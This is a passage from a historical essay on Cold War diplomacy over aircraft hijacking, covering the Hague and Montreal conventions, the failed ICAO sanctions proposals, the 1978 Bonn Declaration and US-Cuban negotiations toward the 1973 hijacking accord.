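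The Soviet Union did not have to vote for the resolution either. The Council adopted the text without a vote, according to the UN's record of *Security Council resolution 286 (1970)*, which lists all fifteen members, including Poland and Syria, as not voting. The resolution named neither the PFLP nor any state that had helped it. The Soviet Union thus joined in condemning the hijackings with little damage to its relations with Arab governments.

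The General Assembly's debate that November gives more evidence of what the Soviet bloc wanted. Thirty-four countries, none of them communist, had sponsored a draft condemning all hijacking "irrespective of the pretext or motive". Tanzania wanted to delete those words and add a protection for asylum, and Lebanon suggested replacing them with "without exception". The sponsors settled on "without exception whatsoever". The United Nations' *Aerial Hijacking or Interference with Civil Air Travel* (1970), a committee report, records these changes and the votes.

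Czechoslovakia and Soviet Ukraine proposed a different amendment. The draft resolution asked states to make the coming conference at The Hague a success, and the two countries wanted the text to address "all" states and call for a convention "on a universal basis". They withdrew the amendment before the vote, and the committee approved the resolution by 99 votes to none, with ten abstentions. The Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Mongolia voted in favour, while Cuba, Algeria, Iraq and Syria abstained.

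The committee also voted on a statement that the resolution could not affect states' rights or duties under refugee treaties. This was narrower than an earlier version, which had protected all rights and duties concerning asylum. Even so, the Soviet bloc had voted for a text that let Western governments keep citing the Refugee Convention when they declined to return someone who had escaped.

### What Moscow asked for at The Hague

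The Soviet Union and the United States took the same side in the two main disputes at the Hague conference. Gillian White, a British government lawyer and member of ICAO's Legal Committee, described both disputes in the International Commission of Jurists' *The Review* (1971).

Both superpowers wanted to require every state to either extradite a hijacker or prosecute him. Other governments argued that a prosecutor might occasionally have good reason not to bring charges, such as weak evidence or humanitarian grounds, and they refused to give up that discretion.

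The other dispute was over extradition. The Soviet Union and the United States wanted to remove some of the restrictions on extradition in national law, and many delegations favoured a rule that a state could not refuse extradition because the hijacker had political motives. White explains that most West European governments, and many others, would have rejected a convention with such a rule. The Americans had sought compulsory return to the state of registration in February 1969. White does not mention a Soviet proposal for this, but Irwin described "hard and loud demands" for extradition by the Soviets and Czechoslovaks, so it is reasonable to think that Moscow would have welcomed compulsory return.

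West European governments had a legal reason as well as a political one to refuse to send hijackers back. As Cohen explains, the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people from being returned to a country where their life or freedom is in danger. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to seek asylum from persecution, but not from a prosecution that "genuinely" arises from a non-political crime. Moscow could argue that hijacking was such a crime. A West European government could answer that the Soviet Union had given the hijacker no lawful way to leave, and would punish him for leaving as well as for the hijacking.

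The Leningrad trial made that answer more convincing. It opened in the last week of the Hague conference, and the death sentences followed a few days after the signing. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, joined the protests, and the issue of its journal that carried White's article also had an editorial welcoming the decision to spare the defendants' lives. After the Soviet authorities had sentenced people to death for a hijacking that had not begun, a Western minister would have found it very hard to defend returning someone who had carried one out.

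Cohen proposed separating hijackers by motive. A person fleeing persecution could receive asylum, while a terrorist or a fugitive from ordinary justice would always face extradition. This might have suited the United States, whose hijackers were often criminals or extortionists. It would have helped the Soviet Union much less, because the landing state would decide who was a refugee, and Western governments would probably have classed most Soviet hijackers as refugees.

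Moscow accepted the compromise in Article 7. White says that the duty to treat a hijacker's case like any ordinary serious offence was aimed at some South American states, which apparently applied different considerations when deciding whether to prosecute political offenders. This duty also served Soviet interests, since a Western prosecutor could not drop a case merely because the hijacker had fled communism.

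The Soviet bloc got the universal treaty that Czechoslovakia and Ukraine had asked for in New York. Any state could sign the Hague Convention in Moscow, London or Washington, and the three governments later registered it jointly with the United Nations, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. A country that the United States did not recognise could therefore join through Moscow, and East Germany became a party.

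The Soviet Union voted for the convention and ratified it before Britain did. Egypt also voted for it, and British foreign office minister Anthony Royle singled Egypt out among the supporters in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1970). Communist governments had wanted compulsory extradition and did not get it, but they evidently thought the compromise was worth having.

Some people in the United States worried instead that the convention might go too far. When Theodore Eliot, the State Department's executive secretary, sent the treaty to the White House for submission to the Senate, he expected no serious opposition but warned that senators might ask how the policy affected political refugees.

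### Few direct talks with Washington

The two superpowers took similar positions at The Hague, but there is little evidence that they coordinated them. The State Department's published documents on hijacking from September 1970 to June 1972 include 45 items. Their summaries describe discussions with Britain, Switzerland, West Germany, Israel and France, but none with Soviet officials. The department sent news of a special ICAO meeting to all its diplomatic posts except Moscow and three others. The published documents are only a selection, however, and officials may well have talked at the conference or through other channels.

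The clearest example of contact between the two governments is from 6 September 1970, when the United States asked the Soviet Union to help if a hijacked airliner landed in Baghdad. None did, so the Soviet government never had to show whether it would put pressure on Iraq.

The next documented American approach to the Soviets came in June 1972. That spring, hijackers had killed the pilot of a Czechoslovak airliner and forced it to West Germany, and two Americans had taken a Western Airlines jet to Algeria with $500,000 in ransom. Pilots' unions threatened to stop air traffic worldwide. Levine reported in *International Efforts to Stop Air Piracy*, a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, that the United States was asking the Soviets to accept a "toothless" statement in the Security Council and was not sure they would. The Council issued an agreed statement later that month, so the Soviets accepted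 it or at least did not block it.

Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, may have made agreement on hijacking easier, but it does not seem to have been the main reason for it. The Soviet Union had joined ICAO and accepted the Hague Convention well before Nixon visited Moscow at the height of détente. Levine's memorandum to Kissinger, détente's main American architect, came only weeks after that visit and might be expected to mention détente if it had produced the cooperation. Instead, the memorandum mentions that the Soviet Union and France had opposed sanctions against states that sheltered hijackers.

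### Hijackers between hostile states after 1970

The Brazinskas case arose before the Hague Convention existed, but Turkey did roughly what the convention would have required by putting both men on trial instead of returning them to the Soviet Union. Turkey freed them under an amnesty in 1974. Two years later they reached the United States, which let them stay despite Soviet requests for their return.

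In August 1978 Hans Detlef Tiede, an East German, used a starting pistol to force a Polish airliner flying from Gdańsk to East Berlin to land at Tempelhof, an American air base in West Berlin. West Germany did not want to prosecute people for escaping from East Germany, but it had also been urging communist governments to support the rules against hijacking. The United States, one of the occupying powers in Berlin, therefore set up a special American court to try him.

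The judge, Herbert Stern, insisted on a jury of West Berliners. The court dropped the case against Ruske because investigators had not properly told her of her rights before she confessed. The jury acquitted Tiede of hijacking and convicted him only of taking a hostage. Stern sentenced him to the roughly nine months he had already spent in custody. The trial satisfied Article 7, but a communist government could reasonably doubt that nine months would deter others from hijacking a plane to escape.

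China and South Korea had no diplomatic relations when six armed hijackers diverted a Chinese airliner to South Korea in May 1983, wounding two of the crew. China had joined the Hague Convention three years earlier. It asked for the return of the aircraft, passengers, crew and hijackers, and sent the head of its civil aviation authority to Seoul with a large delegation. The two governments negotiated directly for the first time and signed a memorandum that used both countries' official names.

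South Korea returned the aircraft and everyone on board except the hijackers, whom it tried itself. A court sentenced them to four to six years, but the government released them in 1984 and let them go to Taiwan, which received them as heroes. China did not get the hijackers back, but it did get a prosecution and a direct channel to a government it did not recognise. Officials could discuss returning an aircraft and its passengers without first settling the political dispute between their countries.

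Even a hostile government could cooperate in some practical ways over a hijacking. When three Soviet citizens forced another airliner to Sinop in 1982, Turkey and the Soviet Union were in a dispute over the recent killing of two Turkish soldiers at the border. Turkey still let a Soviet embassy delegation visit Sinop, a province normally closed to foreign diplomats, according to the report republished by Station HYPO.

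### Defectors and air safety

A sceptic could argue that Moscow wanted the rules mainly to stop people from escaping. Its main losses in 1970 came from hijackings by people trying to leave the country, and it pressed for extradition far more firmly than it supported measures against governments that sheltered other hijackers. When Cuba held the passengers of a hijacked Costa Rican airliner for more than five days in October 1970, and the aircraft for twenty, Irwin considered asking countries with air links to Cuba to suspend them, but he thought the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia would probably refuse to act against an ally.

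Soviet votes in ICAO fit that prediction. In 1972 only the Soviet Union, Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia voted against an American proposal for strict security measures, according to JTA's *ICAO Acting on Sanctions Against Nations Harboring Air Pirates*. Later that year ICAO voted 17 to 1 to call a conference on ways to discourage hijackers, including an American plan to suspend air services. JTA's *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking* reported that the Soviet Union and France were among the eight that abstained.

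But the Hague Convention would have done little for Moscow if it had cared only about defectors. The treaty left Western governments free to give them asylum, and Soviet negotiators knew that West European courts had been lenient. Hijackers would probably face trial and perhaps some years in prison. That might deter defectors, and it would also deter other people from taking a gun onto an Aeroflot flight. After Kurchenko's death, the Soviet government had an obvious safety reason to want to deter those other hijackers as well.

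The Soviet Union's desire to stop defectors is difficult to separate from its concern for the safety of crews and passengers. It let few of its citizens leave, so each successful escape could encourage another, and the next hijackers might kill someone. The first motive probably explains why Moscow pressed so hard for extradition, while the second helps explain why it accepted weaker rules. Moscow kept seeking stronger ones, and at an ICAO conference in September 1973 it proposed that states should prefer extraditing hijackers to trying them where they landed. The United States supported the proposal, but Arab states voted against it, and it fell short of the necessary two-thirds majority.

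## The Montreal Convention and the attempts to penalise safe havens

The Montreal Convention of 23 September 1971 extended the duty to extradite or prosecute from hijacking to sabotage. Like the Tokyo and Hague conventions, it set no penalty for a state that sheltered offenders. The United States and Canada proposed a separate treaty that would let governments jointly cut off flights to such a state, but ICAO's members argued over the idea for three years and never adopted it. In 1978 seven governments promised to impose such a flight ban themselves, and they did so once.

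### Sabotage

Someone who hides a bomb in an airliner's cargo and stays on the ground commits no offence under the Hague Convention, even if the bomb kills as many people as the one on the Swissair flight in 1970. ICAO's Assembly asked for a treaty on such attacks. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, the Legal Committee prepared a draft in London in September and October 1970, and 31 states signed the final text in Montreal a year later.

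Article 1 of the Montreal Convention makes it an offence to:

- use violence against a person on board an aircraft in flight, if this is likely to endanger the aircraft;
- destroy an aircraft in service, or damage it so that it cannot fly or cannot fly safely;
- place a device or substance on an aircraft in service that is likely to do either of these things;
- destroy, damage or interfere with navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight;
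- endanger an aircraft in flight by passing on information one knows to be false.

Attempts and complicity are also offences. The convention treats an aircraft as in service from the start of preflight preparation until 24 hours after it lands, so it covers a bomb that explodes while mechanics are getting an airliner ready. A bomb hoax is an offence only if it endangers an aircraft in flight, so the convention doesn't cover a hoax that just delays a departure.

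A saboteur may be in another country by the time his bomb goes off. Any member state where he turns up must extradite or prosecute him, as it must a hijacker. In Lloyd Jones's judgment, the two treaties come close to establishing universal jurisdiction over these crimes.

The Montreal Convention took effect on 26 January 1973, after ten states had ratified it. Its early members included East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Israel, Canada and South Africa, according to the treaty text held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By June 2025 the convention had 190 parties.

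The Montreal Convention did not cover attacks on people in airport terminals. On 30 May 1972, three gunmen killed 26 people and wounded about eighty at Lod Airport in Israel, but governments did not add a protocol on airport violence until 1988. In 2010 they adopted two more agreements in Beijing. The Beijing Protocol updates the Hague Convention, and the Beijing Convention updates the Montreal Convention by covering the use of airliners as weapons and attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear material. The Beijing Convention took effect in July 2018 but had only 45 parties by January 2023, so most countries still rely on the Montreal text.

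### The American and Canadian plan

Sochor (1987) pointed out in *Terrorism in the Sky* that none of ICAO's treaties on crimes against aviation provides for sanctions against a state that fails to meet its obligations. The United States had tried to change this in September 1970, while the PFLP was still holding hostages in Jordan. It asked the ICAO Council, the organisation's smaller governing body, to support suspending flights to any state that detained passengers for blackmail or failed to extradite or prosecute the hijackers responsible. Washington pushed hard enough that, according to Stevenson's briefing memorandum, American ambassadors were to take the request to the foreign ministers of the Council's members, in person if possible.

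On 1 October the Council adopted a weaker resolution. It allowed any member to call for consultations on joint action, which might include suspending flights. Irwin warned Nixon that the resolution was only a recommendation and that no sanctions would follow automatically. Two weeks later, Nixon (1970) announced in a letter to the Council's president that the United States would put a draft treaty before the Legal Committee.

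By April 1971 a subcommittee was considering a joint American and Canadian draft. *Concerted Action Against States Found in Default of their International Obligations* (1973), a history of the negotiations in a Canadian legal yearbook, explains that the draft defined an "air service state" as any country with an international air service to or from the state in default. A boycott would have depended on these countries, which in Cuba's case included the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia.

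Opponents argued that only the UN Security Council could impose sanctions. The objection had a legal basis, since the UN Charter gives the Council power to order sanctions, but it also suited governments that wanted none. Irwin considered Security Council action against a state that sheltered hijackers "little more than a theoretical possibility". The Council would first have to determine that there was a threat to peace, and any permanent member could veto action. The Soviet Union could therefore have protected Cuba, and the United States could have protected Israel.

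At ICAO's Assembly in Vienna in mid-1971, the opponents moved the plan to a lower-priority part of the Legal Committee's programme. *Concerted Action* records the vote in the Assembly's legal commission as 28 to 24, with 11 abstentions, although the chairman later reported 25 votes against. The majority consisted of:

- the Soviet Union and five of the communist states of Eastern Europe;
- ten Arab states, including Egypt, Syria, Lebanon and Algeria;
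- France and eight African states south of the Sahara, most of them once under French rule;
- Chile, Iran and Pakistan.

The United States, Canada, Britain and Israel voted against shelving the plan, as did India, Brazil and Argentina. So did West Germany, which had opposed the original American proposal nine months earlier. Japan, Spain and Belgium abstained.

Several Arab governments were obvious targets for sanctions, and Irwin had already discussed possible action against Egypt, Syria, Lebanon and Jordan. France and the Soviet Union, as before, had friendly governments to protect, so the division over sanctions was not simply between East and West.

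European parliamentarians were keener on sanctions than their governments. In 1970 PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called for boycotts of airports and airlines in states that tolerated hijacking. PACE later expressed regret that governments had taken none of the substantive measures it had recommended.

### The pilots' stoppage

Airline pilots had been demanding sanctions for longer than most governments. Their international federation, IFALPA, claimed to represent about 70 percent of the world's pilots. JTA's *Pilots Approve Measures Intended to Counter Hijacking Attacks* describes a resolution, passed at the federation's 1969 annual meeting, under which members might boycott any country that failed to punish a hijacker or detained a crew. Later that year, while Syria was holding two Israeli passengers, IFALPA threatened a 24-hour strike unless the Security Council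 acted within two weeks. JTA's *Pilots Associations Agree to 24 Hour Strike if UN Does Not Act* reported that the federation wanted sanctions against states that failed to return everyone on board and punish the hijackers.

After the Lod massacre and two more serious hijackings, IFALPA called a worldwide strike for 19 June 1972. It offered to call off the strike if the Security Council agreed to discuss hijacking, according to The Press's *Air strike in N.Z. "pointless"* (1972). New Zealand's pilots planned to take part, but Australia's did not.

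The one-day stoppage went ahead, and Aviation Week (1972), a trade magazine, welcomed it as a warning to governments, airlines and airports that had been too relaxed about hijacking. But a general stoppage also punished countries that prosecuted hijackers. JTA's *AJ Congress Says Airlines Must Boycott Terrorist Sanctuaries* reported that, on the day of the strike, the American Jewish Congress called it "off target" and urged airlines to boycott only the countries that encouraged or sheltered hijackers.

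Also on 19 June, the ICAO Council ordered immediate work on a sanctions treaty. ICAO's *Council Resolution on Hijacking* (1972) passed by 17 votes to 1, with 7 abstentions. France and Lebanon voted for it, although they had helped shelve the idea a year earlier. Egypt voted against it, and the Soviet Union, India, Indonesia and Nigeria were among those that abstained.

The next day the Security Council unanimously asked states to cooperate more closely against hijacking, in the "toothless" statement that Washington had been seeking. It is hard to tell how much the pilots influenced this. Levine had already reported that the United States was using the public mood after the recent attacks to revive its sanctions plan. He expected little from the Security Council, where the Arab-Israeli conflict could easily divide the members.

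### Failure in Rome

At a special subcommittee meeting in Washington in September 1972, Britain proposed joint action against any state whose treatment of an offender threatened civil aviation safety. Some members still insisted that only the Security Council could impose sanctions on air services.

In January 1973 the Legal Committee, with 58 countries represented, rejected the central parts of the American plan. The committee would allow recommendations against offending states, but neither an ICAO investigation nor joint action, according to JTA's *U.S. Disappointed with ICAO for Rejecting Air Terror Resolution* (1973). At the end of the month it sent four other proposals to a conference planned for August. One, from Nordic states, would have set up fact-finding when a state violated any of the three conventions. JTA's *ICAO Fails to Adopt Measure Against International Skyjacking* reported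 that a State Department spokesman admitted the American plan had "never attracted substantial international support", despite help from Canada and Britain.

In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, written in mid-1973, Rogers still hoped the conference would achieve something. But he complained that the European allies were weak on firm measures against terrorism, and attributed this largely to their dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

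ICAO's meetings opened in Rome on 28 August 1973. Less than three weeks earlier, Israel had forced a Lebanese airliner to land at an Israeli airbase. ICAO's Assembly condemned Israel by 87 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and warned that the organisation would take measures if it happened again. Many delegations were evidently willing to threaten a particular state, though they would not agree to a general system of sanctions.

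Britain and Switzerland proposed amending ICAO's founding treaty so that members would refuse overflight to the airlines of any state that did not comply with the Hague and Montreal conventions. The Assembly rejected this by 39 votes to 25, with 18 abstentions. According to Hansard (1978), opponents again argued that collective sanctions needed the Security Council's authority. They also objected on practical grounds that a state without an airline would lose nothing from an overflight ban, that a ban on a multinational carrier could hurt countries that had done nothing wrong, and that it was unclear how a state could appeal.

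The meetings ended on 21 September without a new treaty or amendment. ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973) was the only result. The Soviet proposal to give preference to extradition failed at Rome as well.

The rivals had accepted a common duty but had not agreed on how to punish countries that failed to carry it out. Under the Hague and Montreal conventions, each government's own prosecutors and courts dealt with the suspect. Under a sanctions treaty, other governments would have judged whether those prosecutors and courts had done enough, and a country might have had to cut off an ally or give up profitable routes. Hijacking had also become a less urgent problem by the time of the Rome meetings. Evans counted only nine hijackings worldwide in the first eight months of 1973.

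### The Bonn Declaration

The idea of a flight ban returned in 1978 among a much smaller group of countries. On 17 July, at an economic summit in Bonn, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan issued the G7's *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), usually called the Bonn Declaration. If a country refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or did not return the aircraft, the seven would immediately stop all flights to it. They would also take steps to halt flights from that country and flights by its airlines from anywhere else.

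*The Group of 7 and International Terrorism* (Blumenau, 2016) uses German, American and British archives to explain why the declaration achieved so little. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, proposed it. Other governments had criticised Japan for giving in to hijackers in 1977, and a joint declaration was an easy way to improve its reputation. West Germany had not planned to discuss terrorism at the summit, but became one of the declaration's main promoters. President Carter later wrote that the threat was aimed at Libya and had worked at once. Blumenau found no evidence in the archives for either claim.

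The seven countries carried roughly 70 percent of airline passengers in the non-communist world, so they could do a good deal of damage to a safe haven without Soviet or Arab consent. However, the declaration was not legally binding, and France argued that the seven would have to amend their bilateral air agreements before acting on it. The West German foreign ministry estimated that changing the 80 treaties involved would take at least eight years.

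France also feared that its airline would lose business to competitors. The Netherlands, Spain, the Scandinavian countries and Switzerland stayed out for the same reason. Switzerland refused even though it had co-sponsored the overflight ban in Rome. That ban was meant to apply to ICAO's members generally, whereas under the Bonn Declaration an airline from a participating country could lose routes to competitors from countries outside it.

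By May 1979, only fourteen countries outside the G7 had publicly joined, including Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines. Algeria politely declined, saying that the question belonged at the United Nations and might affect national liberation movements. West German diplomats had found 31 governments reluctant, including the Soviet Union.

The seven applied the declaration only once, against Afghanistan. On 2 March 1981, three gunmen seized a Pakistan International Airlines flight from Karachi to Peshawar and took it to Kabul, where they murdered a Pakistani diplomat. The aircraft stayed there for six days, then flew to Syria. The hijackers released the remaining hostages after Pakistan agreed to free 54 prisoners, according to Macau Daily Times' *Pakistani jet hostages released* (2017).

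At their summit in Canada that July, the seven leaders accused Afghanistan's government of a "flagrant breach" of its obligations, during the hijacking and by giving the hijackers refuge afterwards (Reagan Library, 1981). The seven then suspended air traffic with Afghanistan. Blumenau points out that they gave up very little, since Western airlines did hardly any business there after the Soviet invasion, and that the suspension was a convenient way to strike at a government Moscow supported. The terrorism scholar Paul Wilkinson had told Time magazine that the declaration should also apply to Syria if it sheltered the hijackers, but the seven never used it against Syria.

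### Pressure without a treaty

The Bonn Declaration had more effect later in 1981. After failing to overthrow the government of the Seychelles, a group of mercenaries hijacked an aircraft to South Africa. The United States and the Seychelles threatened to invoke the declaration against South Africa. South Africa then put the men on trial, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

This case supports the view that enforcement came mainly from bilateral pressure and commercial interests. A government that depended on trade or air links with the United States had reasons to cooperate even without a sanctions treaty. Irwin believed that the United States could lawfully suspend its own flights to an offending state, and that a hint of official approval might lead pilots, travel agents and transport workers to start their own boycotts.

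But this kind of pressure did not always work. After the Western Airlines hijacking of June 1972, the United States asked other governments to intercede with Algeria, but Algeria still gave the hijackers asylum. Its officials complained about the pressure and suspected Washington of being behind the pilots' threat of a boycott.

Airlines' interests could also work against enforcement. Pan American stopped in Damascus once a week, and Syria had made clear it would close its airspace to American aircraft if all such service ended. The airline needed that airspace for its round-the-world flights, so a boycott of Syria would have hurt an American company. Irwin concluded more generally that economic sanctions would be costly and might not change the behaviour of governments with political motives.

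In his 1973 memorandum, Rogers attributed that year's fall in hijackings to passenger screening and the closing of safe havens, above all through the agreement the United States had reached with Cuba in February, and gave no credit to collective sanctions.

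## The 1973 accord between the United States and Cuba

In the accord of 15 February 1973, the United States and Cuba each agreed to try or return hijackers who arrived from the other country. The two governments had broken off diplomatic relations in January 1961, so they negotiated through the Swiss embassy in Havana. Cuba had first proposed returning hijackers in August 1961, but the United States had ignored the proposal. Castro renounced the accord over the bombing of a Cuban airliner, and it lapsed six months later, in April 1977.

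### Accusations and an exchange of aircraft in 1961

In the summer of 1961, many people in Washington and Havana suspected the other government of staging hijackings. Some hijackers encouraged this suspicion. In May, Antulio Ramirez, the first person to hijack an American airliner to Cuba, told the pilot that he was one of Castro's secret agents and had to warn Castro about an assassination plot. Porat's history of the diplomacy, *Plane hijackings between Cuba and the United States* (2024), dismisses both claims. Wilfredo Roman Oquendo, who hijacked an Eastern Air Lines Electra to Havana on 24 July, was an ardent supporter of Castro, but he was also a naturalised American who worked as a nightclub waiter.

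Congressman Emanuel Celler wanted to blockade Cuba until Castro proved there would be no more hijackings, and the Los Angeles Times called for destroying a "pirate nest". Kennedy told members of Congress not to get "overexcited" before they had the facts.

The Cubans had somewhat better grounds for suspicion. The United States had not tried anyone who hijacked a Cuban aircraft, even those who had wounded or killed someone, and Porat thinks this made the accusations against the CIA more believable.

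Cuba also had a grievance about property. Hijackers had brought ten small planes and boats from Cuba, and a Florida court had seized them for the benefit of a local creditor of Castro's government. Oquendo reportedly told Cuba's secret service that he was bringing an American plane in return for the Cuban ones. Cuba held the plane, an Electra worth $3.5 million.

On 3 August, a few hours after security officers had stopped a hijacking at El Paso, Cuba sent a note through the Swiss embassy offering to guarantee the immunity of American boats and planes if the United States did the same for Cuban ones. The Americans agreed. A Cuban patrol boat that three defectors had taken to Miami left for Havana on 15 August, and the Electra flew home the next day. This looked like an exchange, but a State Department spokesman said that it was "definitely not a swap".

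On 11 August, Cuba made its more ambitious proposal, that both governments commit to immediately returning hijackers to the country that owned the plane or boat. The United States never replied, as Kissinger reminded Nixon in *Memorandum from the President's Assistant For National Security Affairs* (1969), when Washington was making "essentially the same proposal" to Cuba. According to Porat, the Kennedy administration did not want to send back Cubans whom it regarded as refugees.

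At two in the morning on 17 August, Che Guevara, the head of Cuba's delegation to a conference in Uruguay, managed to meet Kennedy's aide Richard Goodwin at a diplomat's party in Montevideo. According to the State Department's note on the meeting, they talked for about three hours, and Goodwin made clear that he could not speak for his government. Guevara said that Cuba had not been responsible for any of the hijackings. He said that a "good boy but a little wild" had taken the first plane and was now in jail, but that the Cubans suspected the last hijacker was a CIA provocateur. He feared that further hijackings would be very dangerous.

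Guevara also suggested using talks about hijacking, which the American public could accept, as cover for talks about other disputes, such as expropriated property and Cuba's relations with the communist bloc. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant Special Counsel (Goodwin) to President Kennedy*, Goodwin took the conversation as a sign that Cuba was in economic trouble and wanted an understanding. Kennedy's government did not take up the offer. Guevara had also thanked Goodwin for the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion that April, which he thought had changed Cuba from "an aggrieved little country to an equal", according to the text of Goodwin's report reprinted by The Militant, a socialist newspaper. Cuba also insisted on equality in later exchanges about hijacking, and the word "equality" appears in the first line of the accord.

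### Switzerland and Czechoslovakia as protecting powers

When two countries break off relations, each can ask a third country, known as its protecting power, to look after its interests in the other and carry its messages. Fischer (2010), in *Talking to the Bearded Man*, explains how Switzerland took on this role for the United States. On 2 January 1961, Castro called the American embassy a "nest of spies" and demanded that it reduce its staff to eleven. President Eisenhower broke off relations the next day. In October 1960, the Americans had quietly asked the Swiss about taking on the role, although the Swiss mission in Havana had only an ambassador and a first secretary.

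Cuba chose Czechoslovakia to represent it in Washington. The Czechoslovaks had so little experience representing another country that the Swiss ambassador in Havana had to explain the work to his Czechoslovak colleague.

Whenever a hijacked American airliner landed in Cuba, the Swiss requested its return and helped the passengers and crew get home. In 1965 the Swiss ambassador, Emil Stadelhofer, also negotiated a memorandum of understanding on an airlift for Cubans who wanted to emigrate, which the two governments put into effect by exchanging notes. The airlift brought more than 260,000 people to the United States before it ended in April 1973. The memorandum took the same form as the hijacking accord and came seven years earlier, although Porat calls the accord the first agreement between the two countries since Castro came to power.

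The Swiss disagreed among themselves about how much a protecting power should do. Silvio Masnata, who became ambassador in Havana in 1971, thought that the Americans were making tactical mistakes, but the foreign ministry in Bern told him that Switzerland could not dictate their behaviour. He replied in June 1971 with a letter, *Intérêts américains*, which Swiss historians published in 2014. He compared staying silent to watching someone about to step into an open drain and not shouting. He warned that an American note in the wrong tone could discourage Cuba from signing a hijacking agreement, which he considered a humanitarian goal. He wanted to suggest changes and let the Americans decide whether to accept them.

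### Washington looks for Cuban help

Hijackers tried to take 27 American and Latin American aircraft to Cuba in 1968 and 56 in 1969, by Fischer's count. In July 1968, the United States suggested through the Swiss that Cubans who wanted to go home could use the empty return flights of the refugee airlift. This would have helped only a little, because most of the hijackers were Americans. In December, the United States proposed that both countries return the hijackers of commercial aircraft.

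By then most American officials no longer believed that Castro was behind the hijackings. On 10 December 1968, a House subcommittee reported that it had heard no testimony indicating that the Cubans had "promoted, urged, or supported" them. Two months later, in a memorandum that Kissinger passed to Nixon, Rogers described Cuba as "meticulous" about returning aircraft, passengers and crews fairly promptly. Cuba got some propaganda value from the hijackings, as Fischer notes, but the publicity also made its government uneasy. Castro told the Swiss ambassador, Alfred Fischli, that the hijackings worried him, "especially since most of the hijackers are not completely normal people".

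Cuba's record of returning aircraft probably did more to change American minds than its denials, which it had been making since 1961. Porat also points to a change in Cuban foreign policy after Guevara's death in Bolivia in 1967, as Castro gradually reduced his support for guerrillas and tried to repair relations with Latin American governments, whose airlines were also losing aircraft to Cuba. Still, Rogers knew of no hijacker whom Cuba had tried for hijacking, and Mexico had tried without success to extradite several.

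Cuban officials were slower to give up their accusations. At ICAO's assembly in Montreal in 1970, Claudio Rey Morina, the head of the Cuban delegation, repeated the accusation that the United States had organised and financed the hijacking of Cuban aircraft before hijackings affected any other country. He added that only bilateral agreements between equals could stop hijacking.

This helps explain why Cuba stayed out of the Hague Convention. Porat also quotes President Osvaldo Dorticós, who dismissed ratification as useless while there was "tyranny in the United States". But he said this in October 1968, two years before the Hague Convention existed, so he was presumably talking about the Tokyo Convention. A Cuban note of September 1970 is better evidence. In it, foreign minister Raúl Roa rejected in advance any international agreement on hijacking that did not include every offence in Cuba's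 own law. The Hague Convention covered neither boats nor attacks by exiles.

### Law 1226 and the disagreement over asylum

Cuba answered the American proposals on 1 February 1969. It said it would take back limited numbers of Cubans and would let passengers leave on the hijacked aircraft instead of waiting for a separate flight, provided the Americans took responsibility for their safety. It would not promise to return hijackers "under present circumstances", but said it might take its own measures if hijackings continued at the same rate.

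Castro, Dorticós and Roa signed the resulting law on 16 September 1969. It allowed Cuba to return hijackers to a country that claimed them, if that country did the same for Cuba. Cuba could still give asylum to people who had hijacked a plane or boat for political reasons to escape "a real danger of death or grave repression". Both Roa and Rogers referred to the law as number 1226. A State Department lawyer called it 1276 in a 1971 memorandum, evidently by mistake, and the historians who edited the memorandum give the number as 1226.

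Viron Vaky of the National Security Council staff thought the law might be an invitation to talk about more than hijacking. The United States replied that it was ready to return hijackers to Cuba "on the basis of equality and reciprocity". However, Rogers had told Nixon in October that he expected most hijackers from Cuba to qualify for political asylum. Under the reciprocal promise, Cuba would therefore have returned many Americans, while the United States would have returned very few Cubans.

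The American draft of June 1970 had the same problem. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written for Nixon, says that each government would return hijackers on request but could keep its own nationals and anyone to whom it gave asylum. Rogers was not hopeful, but he argued that a specific proposal would either produce an agreement or "expose Castro's insincerity". Castro had said in April that other governments must accept the Cuban law "article by article without removing a single comma".

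Some of those articles dealt with people leaving Cuba without permission. Feldman's *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs* reports that American officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1971 that they objected to these articles because leaving one's country was a human right and no American extradition treaty treated it as a crime. Feldman noticed that the senators did not ask why the exception for political asylum, which both the Cuban law and the American draft contained, could not solve the problem. The exception would have protected many individual refugees, but the United States would still have had to accept that leaving Cuba without permission was an offence.

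The American naval base at Guantánamo made the disagreement worse because Cubans escaped through it. Castro hinted that the United States might have to close this route to get an agreement. Rogers refused because the base would then have to hold the refugees or hand them back, and discouraging them from entering would be like building a "Berlin Wall".

Cuba also wanted the United States to stop attacks by Cuban exiles. On 12 May 1970 the exile group Alpha 66 sank two Cuban fishing boats and took eleven fishermen hostage. Crowds in Havana surrounded the former American embassy, where the Swiss handled American affairs, and kept the Swiss staff inside for three days until the exiles released the fishermen. Fischli was in Washington from 13 to 15 May to discuss a memorandum of understanding.

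In his note of 29 September 1970, Roa offered to sign an agreement immediately if it followed Law 1226. Fischli asked him several times what he wanted to change in the American draft but got no clear answer. Fischli concluded that Cuba was stalling but did not want to be blamed for the delay.

American officials also considered appearances. The *Memorandum from Arnold Nachmanoff of the National Security Council Staff* recommended a reply that December, although Nachmanoff did not believe Cuba had become more willing to agree. He wanted to keep the Cubans under pressure and deny them "the luxury of retaining the initiative with hollow declarations".

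Fischer speculates that Fischli may have lacked the inventiveness and access to Castro that had helped Stadelhofer, and that a different ambassador might have got an agreement sooner. Fischer acknowledges that this rests on a single Austrian diplomatic report. The American documents give a more convincing reason for the delay, which is that Cuba wanted the return of people whom the United States was determined to keep.

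### The Southern Airways hijacking

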